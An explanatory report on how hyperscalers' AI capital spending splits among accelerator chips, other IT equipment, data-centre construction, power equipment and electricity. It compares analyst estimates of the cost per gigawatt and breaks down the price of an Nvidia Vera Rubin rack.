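# How AI capital spending divides among chips, data-centre construction and electricity

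## What AI infrastructure money buys

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train AI models and answer users' requests. Its owner pays for the computers, the building and machinery around them, and electricity. Most large technology companies publish what they spend on lasting assets each quarter, but few publish how much of it went to chips, construction or power equipment. Most of the available percentages are therefore estimates by outside analysts, and they range widely. Some of the variation reflects uncertainty about prices, but much of it arises because analysts use the same name for ratios of different quantities.

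### The size of the spending

The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and, in many counts, Oracle. Their spending is usually measured by capital expenditure, or capex, the money spent on assets that last more than a year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the combined capex of the first four at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. The companies' own forecasts for the full year total $720–740 billion, which Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, called nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

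| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | about $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | about $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $210.2bn | $720–740bn |

Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from 陆涵之 (Lu Hanzhi, 2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, a Chinese report on the company's results; the rest of the table comes from Fitzgerald. The columns are not perfectly comparable, since Amazon's quarterly figure includes some long-term leases and its forecast covers only cash spending. The total also depends on which companies are counted. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reached $828 billion by adding SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and using the top of every range. The total also includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's capex on warehouses.

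Investors have the most obvious reason to want a breakdown of the total. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, which means they spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. How long that lasts depends partly on how much of the money goes into chips, which need replacing within years, and how much into buildings, which stand for decades. The split also affects how fast a company could stop spending. On Microsoft's July earnings call (Microsoft, 2026), chief financial officer Amy Hood told analysts that if demand changed, the company could just slow its purchases of processors, which have relatively short lead times and make up the largest part of the cost.

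Chip makers and suppliers of transformers or turbines use these spending shares to estimate orders from an announced budget. Economists need them to work out how much the boom adds to national output, because imported chips and local construction affect it very differently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share, on its *AI data centers* page. Policymakers mostly care about the grid. A Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, estimated that US data centres used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and that the computers themselves accounted for roughly half or more of the centres' demand.

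### One dollar, layer by layer

The innermost layer is the accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations. Nvidia is the largest seller, and both it and its smaller rival AMD sell accelerators called GPUs (graphics processing units). Google designs its own, the TPU, as do Amazon (Trainium) and Microsoft (Maia). Foundries such as TSMC manufacture the chips for all these companies, with memory from firms such as SK Hynix. Foundries receive 3 to 4 cents of each dollar that a whole data centre costs, and memory makers about the same, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, Investing.com's summary of research by the brokerage Bernstein. Much of what a buyer pays for an accelerator is the designer's margin, so a company that designs its own can spend a smaller share of its data-centre budget on chips for similar computing power.

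Accelerators go into servers, alongside ordinary processors (CPUs), memory, internal wiring and power supplies. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble many of the servers, and Dell and Supermicro sell them under their own names. The servers go into racks. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a common rack for AI work, is a cabinet just over two metres tall holding 72 GPUs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts its power draw at more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a typical rack in a non-AI data centre. Buyers often pay one price for the whole rack, which is one reason the cost of the chips alone is hard to determine.

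Training a large model requires thousands of accelerators to work together, so the next purchase is the network of switches, network cards and cables that joins the racks into a cluster. Nvidia sells this equipment too, as do specialists such as Arista. In Bernstein's breakdown, switches take about 3 cents of each dollar spent on the site, network cards and copper cabling another 2 to 3 cents each, and storage only 1 to 1.5 cents. Everything described so far is IT equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the cost of individual sites assigns it about two thirds of the capital cost.

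The remaining third goes on construction in the broad sense, which covers the land, the building, and the cooling and electrical systems. This money goes to landowners, building contractors and equipment makers such as Vertiv and Schneider Electric. Racks this dense need liquid cooling. Coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building then cool the water. Bernstein estimates that cooling takes about 4 cents of each dollar and that another 4 cents goes on uninterruptible power supplies, the batteries that supply power until backup generators start.

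Power equipment brings electricity to the site or generates it there. It includes substations, transformers, backup generators (usually diesel) and, increasingly, whole gas-fired power plants. Typical suppliers are Hitachi Energy, Caterpillar and GE Vernova. Bernstein's figures are about 5 cents for transformers and 6 for generators and turbines. With its own gas plant, a data centre can start running before it connects to the grid. According to Epoch AI, this was the plan for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which would connect later to get more power.

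Electricity is an operating expense. The data centre's operator pays a utility or power producer for as long as the machines run, and gets no lasting asset in return. A gas turbine installed at a data centre counts as capex, while the gas it burns is an operating expense. When Epoch AI modelled the yearly cost of a large site, it put substations with servers and buildings under capital costs, and energy with labour, maintenance, water and taxes under operating costs.

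Companies' own labels can combine several of these layers. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, told an investor conference that the company's "technical infrastructure" covers Google's TPUs, Nvidia GPUs, networking equipment, and data centres that Google mostly builds but sometimes leases (*Anat Ashkenazi Morgan Stanley Transcript*, 2026). Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out accelerators, charge customers a single rental price that covers every layer.

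### Capex, operating cost and leases

Operating cost is the recurring expense of running assets. If a company buys $6 million of servers and pays $400,000 a year for their electricity, the $6 million is capital spending and the $400,000 is operating cost.

A company spreads the cost of capex over the asset's useful life, the number of years it expects to use the asset, and deducts a share from profit each year as depreciation. Servers bought for $6 million with a useful life of six years add $1 million a year to depreciation. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet generally uses six years for servers and networking equipment, and seven to 40 years for data centres. After three years, the servers are recorded in the accounts at $3 million, but they still count for the full $6 million in gross property and equipment, which records the original price of everything a company still holds.

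Useful life is a judgement, and companies revise it. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the useful life it assumes for its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years. Without changing what a new $1.5 billion building costs, this cuts its annual depreciation from $100 million to $60 million.

Depreciation also leaves out the cost of the money tied up in an asset. Analysts therefore compare a purchase with a yearly power bill by using an annualised cost, the equal yearly charge that would cover the price plus a return on the capital. They multiply the price by a capital recovery factor, r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the lifetime in years. At 10% over six years the factor is 0.23, so the $6 million of servers costs about $1.4 million a year. Epoch AI's model uses 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for facilities, which last longer.

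Capex also depends on how a company classifies its leases. Accountants divide long-term rentals into finance leases, which they treat much like purchases, and operating leases, which they treat more like rent. Microsoft includes only finance leases in its capex, so a new lease whose payments are worth $1 billion today adds $1 billion if it is a finance lease and nothing if it is an operating lease. Under US rules, one test is whether the lease covers most of the asset's remaining economic life, which many companies interpret as at least 75%. A 15-year lease on a building with 15 years of life left meets that test. If the building has 25 years left, the lease covers only 60% of its life and may well be an operating lease. Hood told investors to expect the July change to cause this shift towards operating leases, and adjusted the company's 2026 capex forecast to about $175 billion because of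 it, with investment plans otherwise unchanged.

### Measuring a site in watts

Analysts usually measure the size of an AI data centre by its power capacity. IT power is the capacity available to the IT equipment alone, and facility power is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is facility power divided by IT power. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and 120 megawatts of facility power has a PUE of 1.2.

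Most published PUEs are based on energy used over a year, which makes them the right figures for estimating electricity bills. Google's was 1.09 in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes cite a 2023 US average of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities, compared with 1.43 for all data centres. But builders need enough transformers for the hottest afternoon, so Epoch AI sizes sites with a "peak PUE", the ratio of total power capacity to IT power capacity. Its default is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else.

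A "one-gigawatt data centre" can mean one gigawatt of IT power or one gigawatt of power for the whole facility. Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power is equivalent to roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power for the same data centre.

Like the purchases, power use comes in layers, each including the one before. Epoch AI estimated from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems that, at full load, a server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, all the IT equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole facility draws 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment. The site therefore draws 2.44 watts for every watt used by a GPU. By these estimates, the share of a data centre's power that goes to "the chips" is 41% if the term means only the GPUs, 63% if it means the servers and 71% if it means all the IT equipment.

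### Why the GPU share has no single value

The same problem occurs with money, and it is worse because the total can change as well as the part. For example, a hypothetical company might spend $20 billion on capex in a year. Half goes into a new AI site, with $4 billion for accelerators, $1 billion for the rest of the servers, $1 billion for networking and storage, and $4 billion for the facility and its power equipment. The other $10 billion goes on warehouses, offices and ordinary computing.

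If the annualised charge is a quarter of the price for IT equipment and an eighth for the rest, close to Epoch AI's factors, the site's annual capital cost is $1.5 billion for IT equipment and $0.5 billion for everything else. Electricity adds $150 million, and staff, maintenance and similar expenses add $50 million, for a total of $2.2 billion a year.

| What counts as "GPUs" | Share of the new site ($10bn) | Share of company capex ($20bn) | Share of the site's yearly cost ($2.2bn) |
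|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators only | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| Whole servers | 50% | 25% | 57% |
| All IT equipment for the site | 60% | 30% | 68% |

Accelerators alone account for 20% or 40% of capital spending, depending on which capex total is used, and 45% of yearly cost. With a broader definition of chips, the share can reach 68%. All of these figures are calculated correctly from the same purchases. The chip share is highest in the yearly cost, even though only that total includes electricity, because the company has to recover the price of the chips over far fewer years than the price of the building. Electricity is about 7% of the yearly cost and isn't part of either capex total, so a pie chart of chips, buildings and power has to show yearly costs.

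Company disclosures seldom match any cell of such a table exactly. For instance, Microsoft's "short-lived assets" are mainly CPUs and GPUs together, and Alphabet reports servers and networking equipment as a combined share of technical infrastructure spending, not of total capex.

A developer budgeting for a new site needs the 40% share, while an investor estimating chip orders from the company's announced capex needs the 20% share. It is easy to mistakenly apply a percentage from a model of one site to a company's whole budget. In this example, that would give $8 billion of accelerators (40% of $20 billion), when the company bought $4 billion.

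## Estimates of the cost of one gigawatt

Developers give the size of planned AI data centres in gigawatts, so analysts usually estimate the cost of one gigawatt and multiply by the planned capacity. Estimates published between August 2025 and December 2026 range from about $30 billion to $80 billion per gigawatt. A good part of that spread comes from different definitions of a gigawatt. Much of the rest comes from hardware prices, which changed by billions of dollars per gigawatt during 2026.

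### The calculation step by step

The engineering method starts from a site's power capacity, which limits how many machines it can run. An analyst subtracts the power used by cooling and other overheads, then divides the rest by the power draw of one rack to get the number of racks. Multiplying that number by the price of a rack gives most of the hardware bill. The analyst then adds networking, if the rack price excludes it, and a facility cost, estimated per megawatt, for the land, building, cooling and electrical systems.

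In June 2026, Foxconn chairman Young Liu put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at up to $47 billion if it uses Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of hardware (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). It would hold about 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. The racks would cost $32.4 billion, or 69% of the total, leaving $14.6 billion for the facility.

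The oddly precise number of racks matches a model that Bernstein had published on 8 June. 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing, 2026) reported its main steps in a Chinese article on Nvidia's costs, and Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), on an October update, gave the overheads behind them:

1. With a PUE of 1.15, one gigawatt of facility power supports 870 megawatts of IT equipment.
2. The AI racks use 90% of that, or 783 megawatts. Other IT equipment uses the rest.
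3. At 220 kilowatts per rack, 783 megawatts is enough for 3,557 racks.
4. At $9.1 million each, the racks cost $32.4 billion.
5. The facility adds about $15 billion, for a total of $47.3 billion.

Bernstein's rack price already includes about $1.3 million of networking, so the model has no separate networking step.

Foxconn assembles Nvidia's racks and presumably knows what they sell for, but Liu's figures are almost certainly Bernstein's estimate rather than independent confirmation of it. They match Bernstein's exactly, including the number of racks, and 董, in *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元*, described Liu as citing data.

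The rack price matters most, because each extra million dollars per rack adds $3.6 billion per gigawatt. It is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported quotes of $5–7 million, and Mujtaba cited a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $8 million. In June, Bernstein's analysts argued that the $8 million figure was too low because it was based on outdated memory prices. By October they had cut their own estimate to $7.52 million, which lowers the cost of the racks to $26.8 billion and of the whole site to $39.5 billion.

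Cheaper memory explains part of the cut in Bernstein's estimate. Bernstein lowered its assumed price for the high-bandwidth memory packaged with each GPU from $48 to $30.60 per gigabyte. It also assumed about a quarter as much storage inside each rack and stopped counting some external storage in the rack's cost. Some of the cut therefore comes from including less storage, and a buyer who still needs that storage has to pay for it separately.

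The number of racks per gigawatt is also an assumption. Nvidia and the Japanese consortium Noetra plan a 140-megawatt site with 382 Vera Rubin racks, according to Tom's Hardware, or about 2,730 racks per gigawatt. This is 23% fewer than in Bernstein's model, and the difference may be due to less efficient cooling, spare capacity or more equipment outside the AI racks. At Bernstein's October price, 2,730 racks would cost $20.5 billion.

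In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) applied the same method to a 200-megawatt campus with Nvidia's GB300 racks, from the Blackwell generation that preceded Vera Rubin. A PUE of 1.2 leaves 167 megawatts for IT equipment, enough for about 1,170 racks at 142 kilowatts each. At roughly $4 million apiece, the racks cost $4.7 billion, and other IT equipment brings the hardware total to $5.6 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh added $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure, for a total of $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt.

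### The main estimates

| Source and date | Hardware | Gigawatt of | Total | IT share | Accelerator share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Aug 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | $50–60bn | about 58–70% (Nvidia products only) | Not given |
| Bernstein, 2025 | GB200 | Facility power | $35bn | 58% | 39% |
| Epoch AI, Nov 2025 | Various | Server power | $44bn | 68% | Not given |
| IBM's chief executive, Dec 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | $80bn | Not given | Not given |
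| Bernstein, June 2026 (repeated by Foxconn) | Vera Rubin | Facility power | $47bn | 68–69% | 30% (38% with memory) |
| Nvidia, Aug 2026 | Vera Rubin | Not specified | $60bn | 67% (Nvidia products only) | Not given |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, Sept 2026 | GB300 | Facility power | $41bn | 68% | Not given |
| Bernstein, Oct 2026 | Vera Rubin | Facility power | $39.5bn | 68% | 36% (42% with memory) |
| Epoch AI, Dec 2026 | Various | IT power | $38bn | 68% | Not given |

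Only Bernstein's estimates give a figure for the accelerators alone. Both 2026 versions put a Rubin GPU at $55,000, or $3.96 million for the 72 in each rack. The GPUs' share of the total rose from 30% in June to 36% in October because Bernstein lowered its estimate for the rest of the site, despite raising its price for conventional memory. Including high-bandwidth memory, which Bernstein priced separately in 2026, raises the shares to 38% and 42%. The 2025 figure of 39% probably includes this memory, so it is more fairly compared with the higher shares, and on that basis the share barely changed in a year.

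Bernstein's 2025 estimate, summarised in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, is the most detailed. It starts from $5.9 million per GB200 rack, of which $3.4 million pays for computing hardware and $2.5 million for the rack's share of the facility. A total of $35 billion then implies about 5,900 racks. The percentages convert into these amounts per gigawatt:

| Item | Share of total | Cost per gigawatt |
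|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | $13.7bn |
| Networking | 13% | $4.6bn |
| CPUs | 3% | $1.1bn |
| Storage | 1–1.5% | $0.4–0.5bn |
| Generators and turbines | 6% | $2.1bn |
| Transformers | 5% | $1.8bn |
| Uninterruptible power supplies | 4% | $1.4bn |
| Cooling | 4% | $1.4bn |

The last four items are the largest in a mechanical and electrical category that makes up close to a third of the total. Land and buildings account for most of the rest. In the October 2026 model, the facility costs less, at $12.7 billion: $4.5 billion for land and buildings, $3.2 billion for electrical systems, $1.8 billion for cooling and $3.2 billion for other mechanical and electrical equipment.

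TrendForce, a market research firm, reached a similar result for hardware at a smaller, 125-megawatt site. Its *AI Data Center Capex Breakdown and Future Outlook* (2025) put servers alone at roughly 60% of the site's capital cost and forecast that this share would rise as operators install more high-end machines.

Nvidia's figures are less precise, since its executives give them in conversation with investors. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held in August 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang said that a gigawatt costs $50–60 billion, of which Nvidia's products make up about $35 billion. A year later, NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) put the total at $60 billion and Nvidia's part at $40 billion. The $40 billion covers CPUs, networking and a new chip from Nvidia's partnership with Groq as well as GPUs, so Nvidia's two-thirds share of the total is not the share spent on accelerators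 alone. It is also a "revenue opportunity", meaning what Nvidia could earn from a customer that buys its whole range.

The company's figures for older hardware have changed as well. On NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (November 2025), Huang put Nvidia's part at $20–25 billion per gigawatt for Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, and about $30 billion for Grace Blackwell. By August 2026 the company had lowered those figures to $18 billion and $25 billion. The lower starting points make the rise to $40 billion look steeper, which helps Nvidia's case to shareholders that it is receiving more of the spending on each site.

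IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, gave the highest figure, $80 billion per gigawatt, in arguing that the industry's investments could not pay off (Fortune, 2025). Business Chief's *IBM CEO* quoted him as saying that 20–30 gigawatts would cost a single company $1.5 trillion, which works out at only $50–75 billion per gigawatt. The $80 billion looks like a round number meant for an argument about returns, and without a breakdown it can't be used to estimate how the cost divides among chips, construction and electricity.

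Some figures quoted as construction costs are actually yearly rents. Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?* lists capex of $12 billion per gigawatt, roughly the midpoint of a $10–15 billion range from Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its notes also describe that range as the yearly rent for GPUs and the facility. Only the rent makes sense, since $12 billion would barely cover Bernstein's estimate for the facility without computers.

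### Converting between kinds of gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Server power is the capacity available to the AI servers alone. Epoch AI's current estimate is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for IT equipment and $12 billion for construction.

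Nearly all of the apparent 14% fall in costs comes from a change of definition. A gigawatt of IT power runs fewer servers than a gigawatt of server power. Dividing $44 billion per gigawatt of server power by 1.14, Epoch AI's ratio between the two, gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26.3 billion is for IT and $12.3 billion is for the rest.

Dividing the $38 billion by the site's peak PUE gives the cost per gigawatt of facility power. This is about $32 billion at a hyperscaler's PUE of 1.2 and $27 billion at other operators' 1.4. The less efficient site looks cheaper per gigawatt only because more of its power goes to cooling and less to expensive computers. Epoch AI's typical figure of about $30 billion lies between the two, as does the $29 billion in its newsletter (Epoch AI, 2025).

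Bernstein's estimates convert in the opposite direction. Multiplying them by the PUE of 1.15 gives the cost per gigawatt of IT power, and dividing them by the racks' 78% share of site power gives the cost per gigawatt of server power. The 2025 row below is calculated as if these ratios also applied to the earlier model, which would mean 132 kilowatts per rack.

| Estimate | Per GW of facility power | Per GW of IT power | Per GW of server power |
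|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | about $30bn | $38bn | $44bn |
| Bernstein 2025, GB200 | $35bn | $40bn | $45bn |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, GB300 | $41bn | $49bn | $49bn |
| Bernstein June 2026, Vera Rubin | $47bn | $54bn | $60bn |
| Bernstein Oct 2026, Vera Rubin | $39.5bn | $45bn | $50bn |

Van Nieuwerburgh's last two figures are equal because the racks in that example use all of the IT power.

Epoch AI's estimate and Bernstein's 2025 model differ by about $5 billion per gigawatt of facility power, but by only $1 billion per gigawatt of server power. The totals differ mainly because the two assume different power losses to cooling and other overheads at a typical site. They also split the total differently. Per gigawatt of server power, Bernstein puts IT equipment at about $26 billion and the facility at $19 billion, while Epoch AI puts them at $30 billion and $14 billion. Epoch AI took its server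 prices from SemiAnalysis and its building costs from the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, while Bernstein relied on industry discussions and third-party infrastructure data.

The same conversion may explain Nvidia's $60 billion. Bernstein's June model estimates $60 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $41 billion for the racks, close to Nvidia's $60 billion total and $40 billion portion. Nvidia's GPU count also suggests that its estimate is per gigawatt of server power. On the August 2026 call, chief financial officer Colette Kress described a first deployment of 4.25 gigawatts at a campus in Portsmouth, and said that each generation of systems there could mean about 1.5 million GPUs. If the two numbers describe the same deployment, that is about 353,000 GPUs per gigawatt. Bernstein's model has 256,000 GPUs per gigawatt of facility power and 327,000 per gigawatt of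 server power.

If Nvidia means server power, its $60 billion per gigawatt is equivalent to $47 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The match with Bernstein's estimate is partly coincidental. Nvidia's $40 billion includes Groq chips that aren't in Bernstein's racks, and Bernstein's racks include parts for which other companies may be paid instead of Nvidia. Bernstein's October price cut also reopened a gap of about $10 billion.

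### Hardware generations, power plants and profit margins

The higher price of newer chips may not explain the remaining differences. By Nvidia's figures, its revenue opportunity per gigawatt rises by 60% from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, but in Bernstein's October model the cost of the whole site rises by only 8%, from $36.5 billion with GB200 racks to $39.5 billion with Vera Rubin racks. A Vera Rubin rack costs 82% more than a GB200 rack but also draws much more power, so fewer of them fit into a gigawatt. Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every generation because, it says, the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time.

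Nvidia's revenue can grow faster than the cost of the site if Nvidia starts selling parts that other suppliers used to provide, such as CPUs and network switches. That would change who gets the money without changing the IT share very much. But Huang also said that the total had doubled from about $30 billion per gigawatt some five years earlier, which is inconsistent with a flat cost per watt.

Bernstein's revisions are a reason not to read too much into the 8%. It estimated $35 billion for GB200 in 2025, about $40.5 billion for the Blackwell generation in June 2026, and then $36.5 billion for GB200 in October. These changes within one generation are larger than the difference between that generation and the next. Memory prices have been moving too fast for any of these figures to stay accurate for long.

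Computing can get cheaper even when the cost per gigawatt rises. According to Bernstein's June note, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin provides about twice the computing power of a gigawatt of Blackwell, so each dollar buys about 80% more computation even at the higher price.

Including on-site power generation raises the estimates only modestly. Epoch AI's model of a typical site assumes grid electricity, so it includes substations but no power plant. Bernstein's 2025 model allots about $2.1 billion per gigawatt to generators and turbines, and Van Nieuwerburgh puts power infrastructure at $2 billion. The consultancy McKinsey assumes $2.2–3.2 billion for generation and transmission, according to notes reproduced in MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025). Adding McKinsey's range to Epoch AI's $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power would raise the total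 to about $32–33 billion, still far below Nvidia's $60 billion, and lower the IT share from 68% to 62–64%.

Profit margins have a much larger effect. All of these estimates use the prices buyers pay, which include suppliers' profits. Bernstein calculated in 2025 that Nvidia's gross profit, its revenue minus the direct cost of its products, made up about 29% of the cost of a data centre, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Without that profit, the same site would cost about $25 billion, and the facility's share would rise from 42% to 60%. Nvidia's overall gross margin was 75% in the quarter it reported in August 2026. If that margin applied to its $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt, the products would cost Nvidia about $10 billion.

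Bernstein estimated in 2025 that a buyer designing its own chips would save 19% on the whole site. The October model shows almost no saving for Google's latest TPU, at $39.0 billion per gigawatt compared with $39.5 billion for Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Bernstein assumes a margin of 55% for Broadcom, Google's chip partner, and 70% for Nvidia. A complete TPU system costs $2.69 million, little more than a third of the price of a Vera Rubin rack, but it draws only 80 kilowatts, so 9,783 of them fit into a gigawatt and together cost $26.3 billion. AMD's racks come to $35.7 billion per gigawatt, and OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, to $34.6 billion.

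The estimates for custom chips are the least certain, because Google and OpenAI disclose less about their hardware than Nvidia does. The estimates also do not measure how much useful work each system does with its power.

### How multi-year forecasts divide their totals

Forecasts for the whole industry run into trillions of dollars, and many include a split between chips, buildings and power. These splits are of limited use as evidence because they were not measured separately. In McKinsey's widely quoted forecast, for example, the split comes mostly from a cost per gigawatt.

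IT Brew (2025) reported that McKinsey expected AI data centres to need $5.2 trillion of capex by 2030 and data centres for traditional computing another $1.5 trillion, for a total of $6.7 trillion. If demand grew faster, AI would need $7.9 trillion. Blockchain News' *AI Data Center CapEx to Hit $5.2 Trillion by 2030*, a second-hand report, gave the capacity behind each scenario.

| McKinsey scenario | New AI capacity | AI capex | Capex per gigawatt |
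|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained demand | 78 GW | $3.7tn | $47bn |
| Base case | 125 GW | $5.2tn | $42bn |
| Accelerated demand | 205 GW | $7.9tn | $39bn |

The average cost falls as capacity grows, which suggests that part of the total is the same in every scenario. A formula of $1.1 trillion plus $33 billion for each new gigawatt reproduces all three totals to within $50 billion. According to McKinsey's notes, as MUFG reproduced them, IT spending includes replacing accelerators every four years. Replacements in existing data centres are a likely source of the fixed $1.1 trillion, since they don't depend on how much new capacity the industry adds. The $33 billion per gigawatt is close to Epoch AI's and Bernstein's 2025 estimates for facility power.

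Blockchain News divided the $5.2 trillion into $3.3 trillion for IT equipment, $1.6 trillion for data-centre infrastructure and $0.3 trillion for power generation. Spread over 125 gigawatts, the $0.3 trillion is $2.4 billion per gigawatt, within the $2.2–3.2 billion that McKinsey assumed at the start. The 6% share for power follows from that assumption, so it isn't independent evidence for it.

Depending on how people group McKinsey's categories, the same forecast can also give very different shares:

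- By type of asset, AI spending is 63% IT equipment, 31% data-centre infrastructure and 6% power generation.
- By type of investor, according to OODA Loop, it is 60% for technology developers, 25% for "energizers" and 15% for builders.
- For the full $6.7 trillion, including traditional computing, McKinsey's *The data center dividend* had $3.5 trillion for servers, $0.8 trillion for storage, $0.8 trillion for electrical and mechanical equipment, $0.4 trillion for power generation and $0.1 trillion for networks. About $1.1 trillion remains for builders.

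The share for "power" is 6% or 25%, depending on which split is used. The 25% includes suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment, most of which the asset split counts as infrastructure. None of these shares includes electricity bills. McKinsey warned that the $5.2 trillion probably understates the investment needed, because that total covers only three of the five types of investor the firm identified.

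Newer forecasts use a similar method. Van Nieuwerburgh projected $10.3 trillion of US investment from 2025 to 2032, with 183 gigawatts finished by the end of 2032 and another 118 later. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the first 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion. The remaining $2.8 trillion would cover a little over half the cost of the later projects. A two-thirds share for IT equipment across the whole boom would therefore be based on the 200-megawatt example. That share would be too high for unfinished sites if developers pay for buildings before they buy computers.

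SemiAnalysis's forecast partly accounts for this timing. According to Stock Alarm's summary, Patel expected 30 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90–100 in 2029, with cumulative AI capex of about $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029. For 2028, Patel forecast at least $2.5 trillion for IT equipment and $1–2 trillion for data centres and energy, which puts the IT share at roughly 56–71%. Divided across that year's 70 gigawatts, the IT equipment alone comes to $36 billion or more per gigawatt. Some construction spending in any year pays for sites that will open later, so the share for buildings rises when the industry is preparing to grow faster, even if the cost of each site stays the same.

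These forecasts also cover how much capacity companies will install, and they differ considerably. For 2027, Patel projects 50 gigawatts and Bernstein projects 43.3, although Bernstein counts AI equipment shipped, which may wait months for a finished building. At Bernstein's October price of $39.5 billion per gigawatt, the difference of 6.7 gigawatts is worth about $265 billion.

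## How much of the hardware bill is accelerator chips

Most of the estimates above put IT equipment at about two thirds of the cost of a site, and GPUs make up about half the price of Nvidia's newest rack. Multiplying these shares puts GPUs at roughly a third of the cost of the site. The rest of the hardware money goes to memory, CPUs, switches, circuit boards, power supplies, cooling parts and assembly, though reports on data-centre spending often treat IT equipment as if it were all GPUs.

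### The parts of one rack

In May 2026 the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated the price of each part of the VR200 NVL72, the rack that holds 72 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* reported that memory accounts for $2,001,600 of the total. PC Gamer pointed out that these are the prices cloud companies pay, so they include Nvidia's profit, even though Morgan Stanley called its list a bill of materials, which normally covers only a manufacturer's own costs.

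The closest comparison to the VR200 is the GB300 NVL72, an upgraded version of the Blackwell-generation GB200 rack. Both have 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. In the table below, the prices of GPUs, memory, CPUs and circuit boards come from Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. The switch-chip figure is the least certain and comes from a personal blog post, Boquillón's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Bill of Materials and the Investment Opportunities* (2026). The assembly charge comes from Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell* (2026), and the cooling figures come from Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026). The last line before the total is the remainder, mainly network cards and power supplies.

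| Part | GB300 rack | VR200 rack | Share of VR200 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs | $2.52m | $3.96m | 51% |
| Memory | $0.37m | $2.00m | 26% |
| 36 CPUs | $0.18m | $0.18m | 2% |
| Assembly | $0.11m | $0.15m | 2% |
| Switch chips linking the GPUs | $0.07m | $0.14m | 2% |
| Circuit boards | $0.04m | $0.12m | 1.5% |
| Cooling | $0.05m | $0.06m | under 1% |
| Everything else | about $0.7m | about $1.2m | 15% |
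| Total | about $4.0m | $7.8m | |

The price of a GPU rises by 57%, from $35,000 to $55,000, yet the GPUs' share of the rack's cost falls from about 63% to 51% because memory gets more expensive faster. Memory accounts for $1.6 million of the rack's $3.8 million increase. For the original GB200 rack, Wallstreetcn put the GPUs' share at about 65% and memory's at only 5–10%.

The memory bill rose 435% partly because the new rack contains much more memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* (the 485% is apparently a slip, since the article gives 435%), the ordinary memory attached to the CPUs grew from 17 to 54 terabytes. If the bill for both racks covered only ordinary memory, its price per terabyte would have risen by about 70%. The site also estimated that the VR200 has $1 million or more of flash storage, while the GB200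 had almost none, so higher prices would account for even less of the increase.

The total also depends on who buys the memory. Morgan Stanley assumed that Nvidia buys the memory modules for the CPUs and resells them at a 70% gross margin. Wallstreetcn reported that the rack would cost about $6.7 million if a cloud company bought the modules directly. The GPUs' share would then be 59% instead of 51%.

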